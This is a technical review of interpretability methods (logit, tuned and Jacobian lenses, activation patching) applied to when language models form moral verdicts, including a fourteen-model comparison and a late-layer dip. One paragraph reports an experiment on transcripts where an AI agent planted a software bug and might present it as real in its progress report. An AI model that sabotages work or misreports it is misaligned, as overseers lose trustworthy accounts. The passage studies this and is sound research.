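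The layer a tuned lens gives does reflect something about the model. For 11 multiple-choice tasks, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the lens's top answer stopped changing. They compared it with the point in training after which the model's answer to the same question stayed fixed. The two were positively correlated on every task, and on 8 of the 11 the correlation was stronger than with the logit lens. Questions that take longer to learn seem to need more layers. But an obvious answer is also easy to forecast, so the correlation fits both the view that the lens shows when the model reaches its answer and the view that the lens forecasts that answer from earlier layers.

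A tuned-lens onset can safely be read as the layer from which a linear map can predict the model's answer. Showing that the model has already reached the answer takes further controls. The most direct one is to use prompts that break the association between the harm word and the verdict. Suppose the model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified". The lens shows a positive gap if the layer already contains the verdict, but −1.8 in the example if it contains only the harm word. Reblitz-Richardson's pairs about lying "to protect" or "to humiliate" a brother would work for this, because both contain the word "lying". However, researchers can only break the associations they think of.

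Activation patching is another control, provided that the two prompts contain the same harm word and get opposite verdicts. If the middle layer contains the verdict, copying its hidden state from one run to the other also copies the verdict, and the recovery is 1. If the layer contains only the harm word, the two hidden states are identical and the recovery is 0. Patching between "Comforting" and "Mocking" cannot distinguish these cases, because a copied harm word would change the answer too.

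The removal test from 2023 does not separate the two cases either. In the harm-word example, erasing the first entry changes both the lens's reading and the final verdict, because later layers use the word to compute the verdict. The test would detect only a cue that the model does not use. Steering is another causal check. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the raw logit lens was better than the tuned lens at identifying the layer where an intervention on Gemma-2-2B works best.

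### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It measures how a slight change to the hidden state at an earlier layer would affect the last layer, and it requires no training on the model's predictions.

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Take the hidden state at layer l and position t, and the last layer's hidden state at the same or a later position t′. The entry in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the last hidden state per unit of change in entry j of the earlier one. These values differ from text to text, so the lens uses an average:

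J(l) = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h(last, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The rest is the model's usual final step:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(unembedding × norm(J(l) h))

If J(l) is the identity, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, but they report that even with ten sequences, the Jacobian lens revealed intermediate steps better than the logit lens and the tuned lens.

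What the output means depends on both kinds of averaging. On a single prompt, the derivative reflects both a direction's general tendency to produce a word and how the model uses that direction in that prompt. Averaging over prompts keeps the general tendency. Averaging over later positions includes words the model might say later, since attention heads can carry information forward from this position. A high score for "wrong" therefore means that, across ordinary contexts, a hidden state like this one tends to make the model say "wrong", now or later. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as what the activation is "disposed to make the model say".

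One of their experiments shows that the lens's top word can be very different from the next word in the text. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" over a range of layers. The rest of the word, "edly", ranked first only in the final layers.

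Interventions suggest the same division between present and later effects. *MicroLens* (2026) compared the directions that the two lenses associate with a word. Writing along the logit lens's direction set what the model output at that position, while writing along the Jacobian lens's direction changed the information later positions received.

For a moral prompt, a strong reading of "wrong" at the word "morally" therefore may not be the answer the model is about to give. The model might be about to write "complicated" and explain two sentences later why some people consider the act wrong. When the prompt forces a one-word verdict, the disposition and the answer should usually agree, but the sizes of the two gaps still can't be compared at early layers.

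Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, provide a construction that would suit a verdict gap. They chose words for doubt and words for certainty, and used the average Jacobian to find the direction at a given layer that promotes each word. They then averaged the directions within each group and subtracted one average from the other. With one positive and one negative answer word, and leaving out their rescaling of each direction to length 1, the result would be

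verdict direction at layer l = J(l)ᵀ (u₊ − u₋)

Here u₊ and u₋ are the unembedding columns of the two words, multiplied by the weights of the final normalisation. The 14 positive and 14 negative words used by Liga and colleagues could replace "doubt" and "certainty". When Braun and colleagues pushed hidden states along their doubt directions, models became hesitant even on simple questions, so the directions affect behaviour.

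### Which layers it can read

The Jacobian lens works better at some depths than others. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the network. Between about 0.38 and 0.92 of the network's depth, they tended to be concepts relevant to the task. In the last few layers, they switched to the next word, and all three lenses gave nearly the same result. An answer word that appears only in those last layers is weak evidence of when the model reached its verdict, because any next word would appear there.

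The early readings could be noisy because these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or because the lens fails to read what they contain. There is some evidence for both. To test the model without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly as they varied the mixture. From a depth of about 0.38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So the model's processing does change where the readings become meaningful.

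However, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calculated how well a single averaged matrix approximates the remaining layers of Qwen3-8B. The errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output, so a lens built on such a matrix could miss a moral verdict in the first third of a network. The onset at 0.38 also comes from one large commercial model, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open how their results vary with model size. The onset may differ in the small open-weight models used in most research on moral verdicts.

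Even at the depths where the lens works well, it outputs a ranked list of single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the lens showed only the fragment "black". The usual verdict words are single tokens, but the list doesn't show how the words relate to each other. If "stealing", "child" and "wrong" are all near the top, the model may be representing the theft as wrong, or representing that something is wrong with the child.

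The model may also reach some verdicts without using the directions that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions at each position over a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions fell to almost zero, but the model classified sentiment about as well as before. Judging that it is bad to mock a crying child may be closer to sentiment classification than to multi-step reasoning. If so, the model could have reached a verdict even when the lens shows none.

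However, one experiment suggests that the lens can detect moral content that affects a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupts its work, then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an AI agent had planted a software bug and had to report on its progress. On a scale where 1 means presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more prominent in the lens's output. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25. The experiment tested honest reporting, not verdicts on someone else's act.

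### When the average misleads

The derivatives are causal because they describe how changing the hidden state changes the output, but their average is less informative about any one prompt. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the lens's readings as descriptive. It does not interpret them as next-word probabilities or as evidence that the model uses the information. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, add that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it summarises. They computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open-weight models and found that the average had visibly different properties from the individual matrices.

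Their theory, published in October 2026, describes which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the strength of its effect in the lens is a product:

|J v| = a × ρ(position) × ρ(context)

The factor a is the average size of the effect of a change along v on the last layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The first of these is high if the effect is similar at successive later positions, and the second is high if the effect is similar from one context to the next. A direction can have a large effect in every text and still not appear in the lens, because these effects cancel.

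Ostrow and colleagues tested this on artificial sequences in which a "key" sometimes reversed the meaning of the next observation. For an ideal predictor, a feature with a completely random key has a context factor of 0. In small trained transformers, the lens ranked the features in the predicted order, but the factor fell much less than the theory implies. They have tested the theory only on toy models like these.

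If this also holds for large models, the lens favours moral words whose effect is nearly always the same, such as "cruel", over features that make an act right in one context and wrong in another. A verdict that depends on context would then be harder to detect than a reaction to vocabulary.

Averaging over all positions also weakens the Jacobian lens. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect within a layer. Building the lens from only the 10 to 20% of positions with the largest effects made it considerably better at finding intermediate concepts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also reports that the average mixes positions where the model does very different things, and that some individual Jacobians are noisy or point to the wrong words.

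Yan and colleagues also report that the total effect declines with depth, which is harder to interpret. As *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out, one can rescale a network's hidden states at any layer without changing what the network computes. The Jacobian then grows or shrinks by the inverse factor, so its size can't be reliably compared across layers. Rescaling doesn't change proportions within a single layer. It doesn't change the lens's readings either, because the final normalisation removes the factor.

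Yan and colleagues also show that the average Jacobian would equal the slope of a least-squares regression from the earlier layer to the last if hidden states were Gaussian and the last layer depended only on the earlier layer's hidden state at the same position. The Jacobian lens would then be a kind of linear forecast, like the tuned lens. But real hidden states are far from Gaussian, and the last layer also draws on other positions.

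The two-axis example shows how much the second condition matters. Let x be the first entry, which records the harm word, and let c be 1 if the word has its usual meaning in the context and −1 if the context reverses it. The final gap is 3 × x × c, so its derivative with respect to x is 3 in 90% of prompts and −3 in the rest. The derivative averages 2.4, so the Jacobian lens shows a gap of 2.4 on a typical prompt, larger than the tuned lens shows, although the middle layer contains no verdict. If the context reversed the word's meaning in half the prompts, the average would be 0. If the later layers ignored x and worked out the verdict from other positions, the derivative would be 0 on every prompt.

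| Content of the first entry | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens | Recovery from patching (same harm word, opposite verdicts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| A harm word that later layers combine with the context | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| A harm word that later layers ignore | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

The Jacobian lens avoids false readings from features that merely accompany the verdict, but not from features the model uses to reach it. In moral prompts, the model nearly always uses the loaded words to reach its verdict. An early rise in either lens therefore needs the patching control before it counts as a verdict.

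## Fourteen models compared: when the verdict appears and why it dips late

In their November 2026 study, Liga and colleagues used activation patching, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on the same short moral prompts. They patched all 14 models layer by layer and fitted a Jacobian lens for the eight smallest. They mainly wanted to know whether a model uses the same components to judge a theft as it does to judge a rude remark or a risky shortcut, and they label their measurements of depth as exploratory.

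### Moral pairs and their controls

The minimal pairs follow a format from Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, who compared prompts such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". The new study adds pairs that people judge by some other standard, and descriptive pairs, in which nobody's conduct is at issue:

| Kind of pair | Number | Example (better / worse version) |
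|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Manners | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
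| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The five annotators chose the better version in each pair and rated, from 0 to 3, how much the difference concerned each of the five standards. On the moral standard, the retained moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2. Liga and colleagues rejected 15 pairs, mostly because a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. They did not reject any pair over disagreement about which version was better, so a positive verdict gap on these pairs means that the model's verdict matches that of nearly all the annotators.

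The moral pairs and the pairs about other norms use the same four sentence templates, with edits of similar size in similar places. This matters because phrase length and the position of the changed word might affect how soon the information reaches the end of the prompt. The descriptive pairs are all noun phrases in a single template, so if their timing differs from the rest, the grammar could be the reason.

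Each prompt consists of the two sentences about a sunny day and a flat tire, then the phrase, then either "is morally" or just "is". The models are Llama (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters), Gemma (2 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 14 billion), with a base and an instruction-tuned version at every size. For each model, the researchers excluded pairs whose verdict gap (here S for the better version minus S for the worse one) was below 0.02, which left 67 to 79 of the 80 moral pairs.

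Adding "morally" raises the median gap on moral pairs from 0.71 to 1.00, out of a possible 2. It makes almost no difference on pairs about other norms (0.68 and 0.69). On descriptive pairs the gap shrinks from 0.64 to 0.37, presumably because few texts use "morally" to describe things like a harvest.

### The word "morally" delays the verdict

To find the layer at which the verdict reaches the final position, Liga and colleagues copied that position's hidden state, one layer at a time, from the run on the better version into the run on the worse one. With prompts ending in "is", the patch first recovered half of the verdict gap at a median depth of 0.53 across the 14 models (range 0.39 to 0.63). With "is morally", the median was 0.67 (range 0.48 to 0.80). In a 32-layer model, these medians correspond to roughly layers 17 and 21.

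The subject of the phrase made little difference to the layer at which pairs reached half recovery. Without the word "morally", moral pairs and pairs about other norms reached it at the same layer in 11 of the 14 models. With the word, the layer was the same in seven models and differed by one in six of the other seven. So the verdict that mocking a child is wrong seems to take as many layers to form as the verdict that hacking at a hedge is bad.

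Equal timing fits the study's main result. In each model, the researchers selected ten attention heads with large effects on moral answers and measured their share of the total effect of all heads. They then divided the share on moral pairs by the share on pairs about other norms. Pooled over the models, this ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. But equal timing alone does not prove a shared mechanism because, as Liga and colleagues acknowledge, a separate moral computation could run at the same layers as the general one.

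Before the information reaches the final position, it sits partly at the words that differ. For moral pairs and other norms, patching the hidden states at those words recovered half of the gap only up to a depth of 0.21 to 0.27. From there until at least 0.5, patching either those words or the final position alone recovered less than half. The information must be spread over several positions in this stretch, perhaps on the words after the edit. The attention layers also contribute most here, at a depth of about 0.4, as expected if heads are moving the information along. In descriptive pairs, patching the changed words recovered half of the gap up to a depth of 0.41 to 0.47.

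A high patching score can mislead. Copying the output of the first feed-forward block at every position recovered 70 to 80% of the gap in every model, even though no model has computed a verdict by then. The block's output identifies the changed word, and the remaining layers can compute the verdict from it.

The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the final position. In most of these pairs the changed word is loaded, as "mocking" is, so the hidden state at a depth of 0.53 might contain little more than an unpleasant word that later layers turn into a verdict. The control from the harm-word example would settle this. Liga and colleagues had 73 pairs that differ only in a neutral word, but they used them to test individual neurons, not to patch layer by layer. So the depths of 0.53 and 0.67 are best read as the points by which the decisive information has arrived, in whatever form.

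It is unclear why one extra word delays the verdict by about a seventh of the network's depth. The simplest explanation is that the word adds a step. When a prompt ends in "is", the model collects the information at that word and answers from there. If "morally" follows, the model may still collect much of the information at "is", and a later attention head then has to move it to "morally". Another explanation is that the request for a moral judgment triggers extra processing, but hedges and statistics would have to trigger it too, since the delay is nearly the same for them.

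The scoring could also produce a delay. S is a difference of probabilities, so it flattens near its extremes. Suppose that all the probability goes to the answer words, and that the logarithm of the positive-to-negative ratio is 1 for the better version and −5 for the worse one. The scores are then 0.46 and −0.99. A patch that moves the worse version halfway on the logarithmic scale, to −2, raises its score only to −0.76, which is a recovery of 0.16 instead of 0.5. More extreme answers can therefore push half recovery to a later layer. But on pairs about other norms, adding "morally" barely changes the size of the gap, and the delay still appears, so the scoring is probably not the main cause.

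Another prompt from the study could separate these explanations. "Morally speaking, comforting a crying child at the playground is" calls for a moral judgment but ends in "is". If half recovery moved back to about 0.53 with this prompt, the extra final word would have caused the delay. Liga and colleagues used the prompt to study sparse-autoencoder features but did not patch it layer by layer.

### What the Jacobian lens shows in eight models

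Liga and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to the final position at every layer in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. They lacked the computing resources for larger models. They averaged the derivatives over 100 paragraphs of Wikipedia text for most of these models and 50 for the two Llama-3.2-3B models.

They first tested whether a layer contains information about the kind of norm at stake when the prompt does not ask for it. They used the prompts ending in "is" and recorded the lens's probability for words such as "morality" and "ethics". This probability began to separate moral pairs from pairs about other norms with an AUROC above 0.75 at a depth of 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the model. The AUROC peaked at 0.95 to 0.99, at a depth of 0.6 to 0.9.

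The lens also distinguished the five standards. At the best layer of the Llama and Qwen models, the most probable standard matched the annotators' choice for 77 to 89% of the pairs, against 20% by chance. At the output, this fell to 31 to 67%, because the model was about to produce a word like "good". In the two Gemma models, the five-way distinction appeared only at the output, with accuracies of 47% and 75%. When the prompt ended in "morally", the moral words were the most probable for nearly every pair, including those about manners and taste. They still scored higher on the moral pairs than on the others, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.96.

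Some of the early separation may reflect the topic, since moral pairs mention strangers and theft more often than hedges. To control for this, the researchers wrote 35 "twins", most of which differ only in who bears the consequence. For example, "driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" is a moral matter, but with "your own seatbelt" it is mainly a matter of prudence. They trained a linear classifier on the main pairs and applied it to the twins at the layer of the deepest of the ten selected heads. It gave the moral twin the higher moral score about 90% of the time, so the hidden state at that layer contains more than the topic. The test does not show whether this is also true at a depth of 0.2, where the lens has only begun to separate the main pairs.

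The verdict showed up later in the lens. In the Llama and Qwen models, the gap between the two versions reached half its final size at a depth of 0.6 to 0.9. The verdict appeared late in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B and only at the output in the base model. Moral, other normative and descriptive pairs followed no consistent order across models, although their depths within a model could differ by up to 0.18.

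The two thresholds measure different things, so the order in which a model reaches them doesn't show that it works out what kind of matter it is facing before judging it. Both are halfway marks, since an AUROC of 0.75 is halfway between chance and perfect separation. But an AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank, so it can be high even when "morality" has a probability of one in ten thousand. The verdict gap is a difference of probabilities, so it stays tiny until the lens gives the answer words a substantial share of the probability. A fair comparison would need an AUROC for how well the lens separates better versions from worse ones at each layer, which the study does not report.

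The kind of norm also contributes little to the verdict. For each layer tested, the researchers found the lens direction that separates moral words from words for the other standards. They removed it, reversed it or replaced it with the direction for safety words. On prompts without "morally", these changes lowered the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 8% in most models, and by up to 19% in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B. The gap for other norms fell by about half as much or not at all. In seven of the eight models, the loss was specific to moral pairs.

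The verdict seems to appear late in Gemma-2B partly because of the lens. In patching, all 14 models reached half recovery by a depth of 0.80 with "morally" and 0.63 without it. Gemma-2B's final position therefore contains much of what determines the answer well before the lens shows half of the verdict.

### Reversing the answer direction

To test whether the models use what the lens displays, Liga and colleagues took the direction that, according to the lens, promotes the positive answer words over the negative ones at a given layer, and reversed it in the hidden state at the final position. If v is this direction, the new hidden state is

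h′ = h − 2 (h·v / |v|²) v

The factor of 2 reverses the sign of the component along v; without it, the operation would delete the component, as in amnesic probing. The researchers applied the operation at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the depth, and compared its effect with that of ten directions built from random pairs of vocabulary tokens.

From about three quarters of the depth onward, this direction behaved like the verdict. In the four Llama models and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B, reversing it at those layers removed most or all of the verdict gap. In Llama-3.2-1B, with "morally" in the prompt, the gap fell by 112% on moral pairs, 104% on other norms and 108% on descriptive pairs. On moral pairs, a gap of 1.00 would become about −0.12, so the worse version would score slightly higher. The effect was smaller in the base Gemma-2B and the two Qwen models.

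This is good evidence of causal use, because the later layers turn a change along this one direction into a different answer. The effect falls short of a complete reversal, in which the gap would go from 1.00 to −1.00, a fall of 200%. That would happen if the whole difference between the two versions ran along v and the remaining layers passed it on unchanged. In Llama-3.2-1B, either much of the difference lies along other directions, or later layers restore some of it from earlier positions in the prompt.

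The experiment tested only three depths, so it cannot show exactly at which layer the verdict appears. It also cannot distinguish a judgment of the whole act from a reaction to the word "mocking" that already favours "wrong", because both would lie along the answer direction, and reversing that direction would change the answer either way.

For all 14 models, the researchers also built a direction without the lens. Using half of the moral and other normative pairs, they subtracted the average hidden state for the worse versions from the average for the better ones, then added the difference to the prompts from the other half. At three quarters of the depth, adding it once raised the score of both versions by 40 to 240% of the pair's gap. Scores rose for moral, other normative and descriptive pairs alike. Directions computed from moral pairs alone and from other norms alone had cosines of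 0.72 to 0.94 with each other, so at this depth the models mostly represent "morally bad" and "bad in some other way" along the same line. An intervention on that line would therefore also change how a model judges breaches of other norms, such as bad manners.

### The late dip

Barez and colleagues write that logit-lens predictions usually start out diffuse and narrow towards the output in later layers, though with exceptions. The moral prompts are an exception. The score of the better version turns negative in the late layers, then recovers before the output. For a phrase like "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally", the lens would give words like "wrong" higher scores shortly before the model answers with words like "right". Liga and colleagues report this dip in an appendix and base no claim on it.

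The dip can make a verdict's measured onset later. The dip's lowest point comes at a median depth of 0.8 to 0.95. An onset rule that requires a single prompt's score to stay above half of its final value would put the onset after the dip, even if the score first passed that level much earlier.

The dip first appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, on the 73 moral pairs used to find the ten heads. It averaged 0.43 on the scale of S, with a median of 0.31, while the average verdict gap on these pairs was 0.39. On pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the dip averaged 0.22, against a gap of 0.25. On descriptive prompts with endings such as "is typically", it averaged 0.10, with a median of zero. This suggested that the wording "is morally" caused the dip, although the descriptive prompts also differed in content.

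The 227 new pairs come with both endings, so they can help show whether the construction or the moral content causes the dip. The dip should vanish when the prompt ends in "is" if the construction causes it, but remain for moral pairs if moral content does. The results were mixed. With "morally" in the prompt, the dip was about the same size on moral pairs and other norms. When the prompt ended in "is", the dip shrank in the small Llama models. It fell from between 0.37 and 0.64 of the verdict gap to 0.00 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.07 in its instruction-tuned version and 0.16 in the base Llama-3.2-3B.

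The larger models still showed the dip on moral pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dip was 0.38 of the gap on moral pairs and 0.20 on other norms, a ratio of 1.9 with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.6. The ratio was 2.9 in the instruction-tuned version and 3.6 and 4.3 in the two Qwen2.5-7B models. It was 2.1 and 2.6 in the two 14B models, but their intervals included 1, so the dip may not be larger on moral pairs in those models.

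For the eight models up to 3B, the researchers repeated the measurement with the Jacobian lens:

| | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs, with "morally" | Median dip of 0.25 of the gap over 14 models | As large or larger in six of the eight models, smaller in Gemma-2B-IT, absent in Gemma-2B |
| Other norms, with "morally" | 0.22 of the gap | Also present |
| Descriptive pairs, with "morally" | 0.07 of the gap | As large as for moral pairs |
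| Llama-3.2-1B, moral pairs, without "morally" | No dip | A dip |
| Moral pairs against other norms, without "morally" | About two to four times as large in the larger models | Larger, clearly so in six of the seven models with a dip |

The dip is therefore not peculiar to the logit lens, but the agreement between the two lenses is weaker evidence for this than it seems. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that they are identical at the last layer. At a depth of 0.8 to 0.95 only a few layers remain, so the Jacobian lens has little left to correct. The two still disagree about Llama-3.2-1B without "morally" and about the descriptive pairs, so the choice of lens matters even this late.

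### Both versions dip together

More importantly, the score of the worse version in each pair dips too. Suppose the better version scores 0.2 at some layer and the worse one −0.3, and a few layers later they score −0.1 and −0.5. The better version is still ahead, and the gap has only shrunk from 0.5 to 0.4. The judgment can look reversed if we consider only the better version's score, because it changed from positive to negative.

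This is close to what Liga and colleagues found. With "morally" in the prompt, the gap between the two versions' scores dipped by at most a third as much as the better version's score did, through both lenses. The late layers mostly move both versions towards the negative words and then back, without changing their order. Most of the dip is therefore not a reversal of judgment, though a researcher who plotted only the prompts about comforting and helping could easily have mistaken it for one.

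If "wrong" is a likely word after "morally", the phrase "is morally" explains part of this common shift. That fits the similar dips for moral pairs and other norms, and it fits the near disappearance of the dip in small Llama models when "morally" is missing. The descriptive pairs fit less well, because they have the same ending and so should dip too. They do through the Jacobian lens, but through the logit lens their dip is only 0.07 of the gap. Their verdict gaps are also smaller, so a shift of the same absolute size should be a larger share of the gap.

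The construction cannot explain why the dip is larger on moral pairs than on other pairs when "morally" is absent. Vocabulary is a likely explanation, because even the better version of a moral pair often names a harm. For example, stealing medicine for a dying child may be justified, but the phrase contains "stealing" and "dying". The researchers ran the words of each phrase alone and found that those in the better moral versions were more negative for the models than those in the better versions of other pairs. Adjusting for the most negative word in each phrase removed about half of the difference in the dip. On prompts without "morally", they attribute the difference to vocabulary in four models and call it undecided in seven. Only Qwen2.5-7B still showed a clearly larger dip on moral pairs after the adjustment.

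The stronger evidence against a purely lexical explanation is that, among pairs of the same kind, phrases with harsher words did not dip more (rank correlations were mostly between −0.3 and 0.1). However, harshness was measured by each phrase's single most negative word, which is a crude summary of the phrase. The timing is weaker evidence. The changed word reaches the final position at a median depth of 0.4 to 0.7, well before the dip is at its lowest, but a word can affect the output many layers after it arrives.

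The evidence for moral content as an explanation is therefore fairly weak. Moral content would explain why moral pairs dip more than other norms without the cue, but only one of the 12 classified models shows a clear remainder. In the seven undecided models, moral content could have a real effect that is too small to detect with this many pairs.

Part of the dip could also arise because neither of the two lenses adds a constant, as the tuned lens does, for what the remaining layers contribute on average. If the last few layers push nearly every prompt of this type towards positive words, both lenses will give readings that are too negative until those layers have run, for both versions of a pair. Liga and colleagues did not fit a tuned lens, but even a tuned lens would correct only for the average over ordinary text, so a push that occurs only after "is morally" would still show up as a dip.

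Lens readings also drop in late layers on tasks unrelated to morality. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B on a classification task in which the labels of the worked examples can override the meaning of the text. At layers 9 to 11 of 16, the lens gave the correct answer almost every time. By layer 14, its accuracy had fallen to zero where the labels interfered and to 49% in the control condition. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models had to count the characters in a word. Probes could find the correct count in the hidden states, but late layers increasingly favoured wrong answers, mostly because of the last two layers.

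In these cases the correct answer lost to a competitor, whereas after the moral dip the score recovers by the output, and the better version mostly stays ahead throughout. *In-Context Fixation* also confirmed the late override by patching. Liga and colleagues measured the dip by running each prompt once and did not intervene on the layers where it occurs, so it is unknown whether the final verdict depends on the dip.

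## How many layers the choice of readout moves the result

A tuned lens might change both the late dip and the layer at which a moral verdict first appears. A literature search in December 2026 found no study that applies a tuned lens to moral verdicts, though one may exist. The only match was the fourteen-model comparison by Liga and colleagues, which used the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. For now, the evidence on how far a tuned lens moves an onset comes from other tasks, such as naming capitals, continuing a list of weekdays or answering questions about a passage.

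### Two to five layers with a tuned lens

The clearest measurement is in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a 2026 study by Jayadev Billa. Its prompts each have one correct next token and cover arithmetic ("2 + 5 = "), geography, sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,"), word changes such as opposites and plurals, and analogies. At each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, Billa recorded how often the logit lens ranked the correct token first among about 256,000 tokens. The correct token never ranked first in layers 0 to 15. Accuracy then rose steeply between layers 18 and 24, which is 69% to 92% of the way through the model.

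Billa also trained tuned lenses for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-1.5B and Pythia-2.8B, each on 100 million tokens of web text. With these lenses, the answers emerged two to five layers earlier. That is 0.08 to 0.19 of the network in Gemma-2-2B and slightly less in the other two models, which have 28 and 32 layers. For Pythia, the new lens gave nearly the same accuracy curves as one already released by the research group EleutherAI (rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99), so the result does not seem to depend much on the details of training.

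The tuned lens still lagged far behind a nonlinear probe on some tasks. This probe was a small neural network that adjusted the hidden state before the model's usual final step. Billa trained it on the correct answers, and compared the first layer at which it was right on more than half of the prompts with the first layer at which the logit lens was right on more than a tenth:

| Task | Probe above 50% | Logit lens above 10% | Lead of the probe, in layers | Lead in depth |
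|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | Layer 1 | Layer 19 | 18 | 0.69 |
| Geography | Layer 7 | Layer 22 | 15 | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic | Layer 11 | Layer 21 | 10 | 0.38 |
| Word changes | Layer 19 | Layer 18 | −1 | −0.04 |
| Analogies | Layer 20 | Layer 17 | −3 | −0.12 |

A correction of two to five layers closes only part of the gap on the first three tasks. Billa concludes that the early layers contain these answers in a nonlinear form. They may, but the probe could also be computing part of the answer itself. To continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," it only needs to detect "Wednesday" and apply the rule that Thursday comes next, which it can learn from its training prompts.

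The accuracies also indicate that the probe does not simply show the answer the model is about to give. At its best layer, the probe was right on every geography prompt, while the model was right on only 60%. The tuned lens also beat the model, reaching 70% on the same task at layer 22, even though it was trained without the correct answers.

The two thresholds can also change which readout comes first. On word changes, the logit lens peaks at 51%, at layer 24. If both readouts had to reach 50%, the probe would lead by up to five layers on this task instead of trailing by one. On geography and analogies, the logit lens never reaches 50%, so it would have no onset.

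### The last layer, and the best layer for steering

One of the differences Billa found is probably an error in the logit-lens readings. At the last layer of Qwen-1.5B, the logit lens was right on 0.2% of geography prompts, compared with 58% for the tuned lens. Gemma-2-2B also showed a drop at the last layer, but the tuned lens did not remove it. Billa attributes the drop in Qwen to a mismatch in normalisation and suggests that Gemma's last layer represents information differently.

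The logit lens has to match the model's output at the last layer, so a real difference between layers cannot explain either drop. If they don't match, there was an error in extracting or normalising the hidden state. For example, the lens may have normalised the state a second time, because some software returns the last hidden state already normalised.

A faulty last reading distorts any onset rule that uses the final value of the curve. If the true final verdict gap is 3.0 but the last reading is 0.2, a rule that places onset at half the final value will pick the first layer to reach 0.1 instead of the first to reach 1.5. Comparing the last reading with the model's actual output would reveal the error.

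Billa also used the two lenses to choose a layer for steering, which here means adding a direction to the hidden state to make a particular answer more probable. For each task, the chosen layer was the one where the lens was most accurate. The comparison was with the best of all 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B:

| Task | Prompts with the target answer | Effect at the logit lens's layer, % of best | Effect at the tuned lens's layer, % of best |
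|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74 | 100 | −2 |
| Geography | 56 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Sequences | 10 | 100 | 47 |
| Word changes | 4 | 99.7 | 88 |
| Analogies | 3 | 100 | 8 |

The logit lens does better than the tuned lens on four of the five tasks. Billa's explanation is that the model decodes the direction added during steering with its own final step, without the tuned lens's correction, so the logit lens measures what matters for steering.

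The explanation is plausible, but the four-to-one score is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the four wins rest on steering directions computed from ten or fewer prompts with the target answer. On the two tasks with more prompts, each lens won once, and the losing lens both times had chosen the last layer, where readings in Gemma are suspect. When Billa excluded the last layer, the logit lens found the best layer for geography too. So the logit lens is probably the better guide to where a simple intervention works, at least in this model. The earliest layer where a tuned lens shows a moral verdict may not be the right place to intervene to change it.

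### Six layers on one prompt

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports a six-layer shift in a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters, built from units designed to be easy to interpret. The model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Words related to this answer appear from layer 3 with the tuned lens, but only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens.

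This is weak evidence for a general six-layer shift, because it comes from one prompt and the two lenses did not decode the same vectors. Oskin applied the logit lens at the final position throughout, but chose the tuned lens's position separately for each component, taking whichever gave the most relevant words. Searching over positions makes finding relevant words at an early layer more likely with any lens.

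Most of the early words are also not the answer. At layer 5, the output of the feed-forward block decodes to "opposite". The tuned lens ranks "worst" fifth at layer 3 and first only in layers 9 to 11, so requiring the answer to rank first would give a late layer with this lens as well. For a moral prompt, it would similarly be a mistake to count the appearance of "harm" at an early layer as a verdict.

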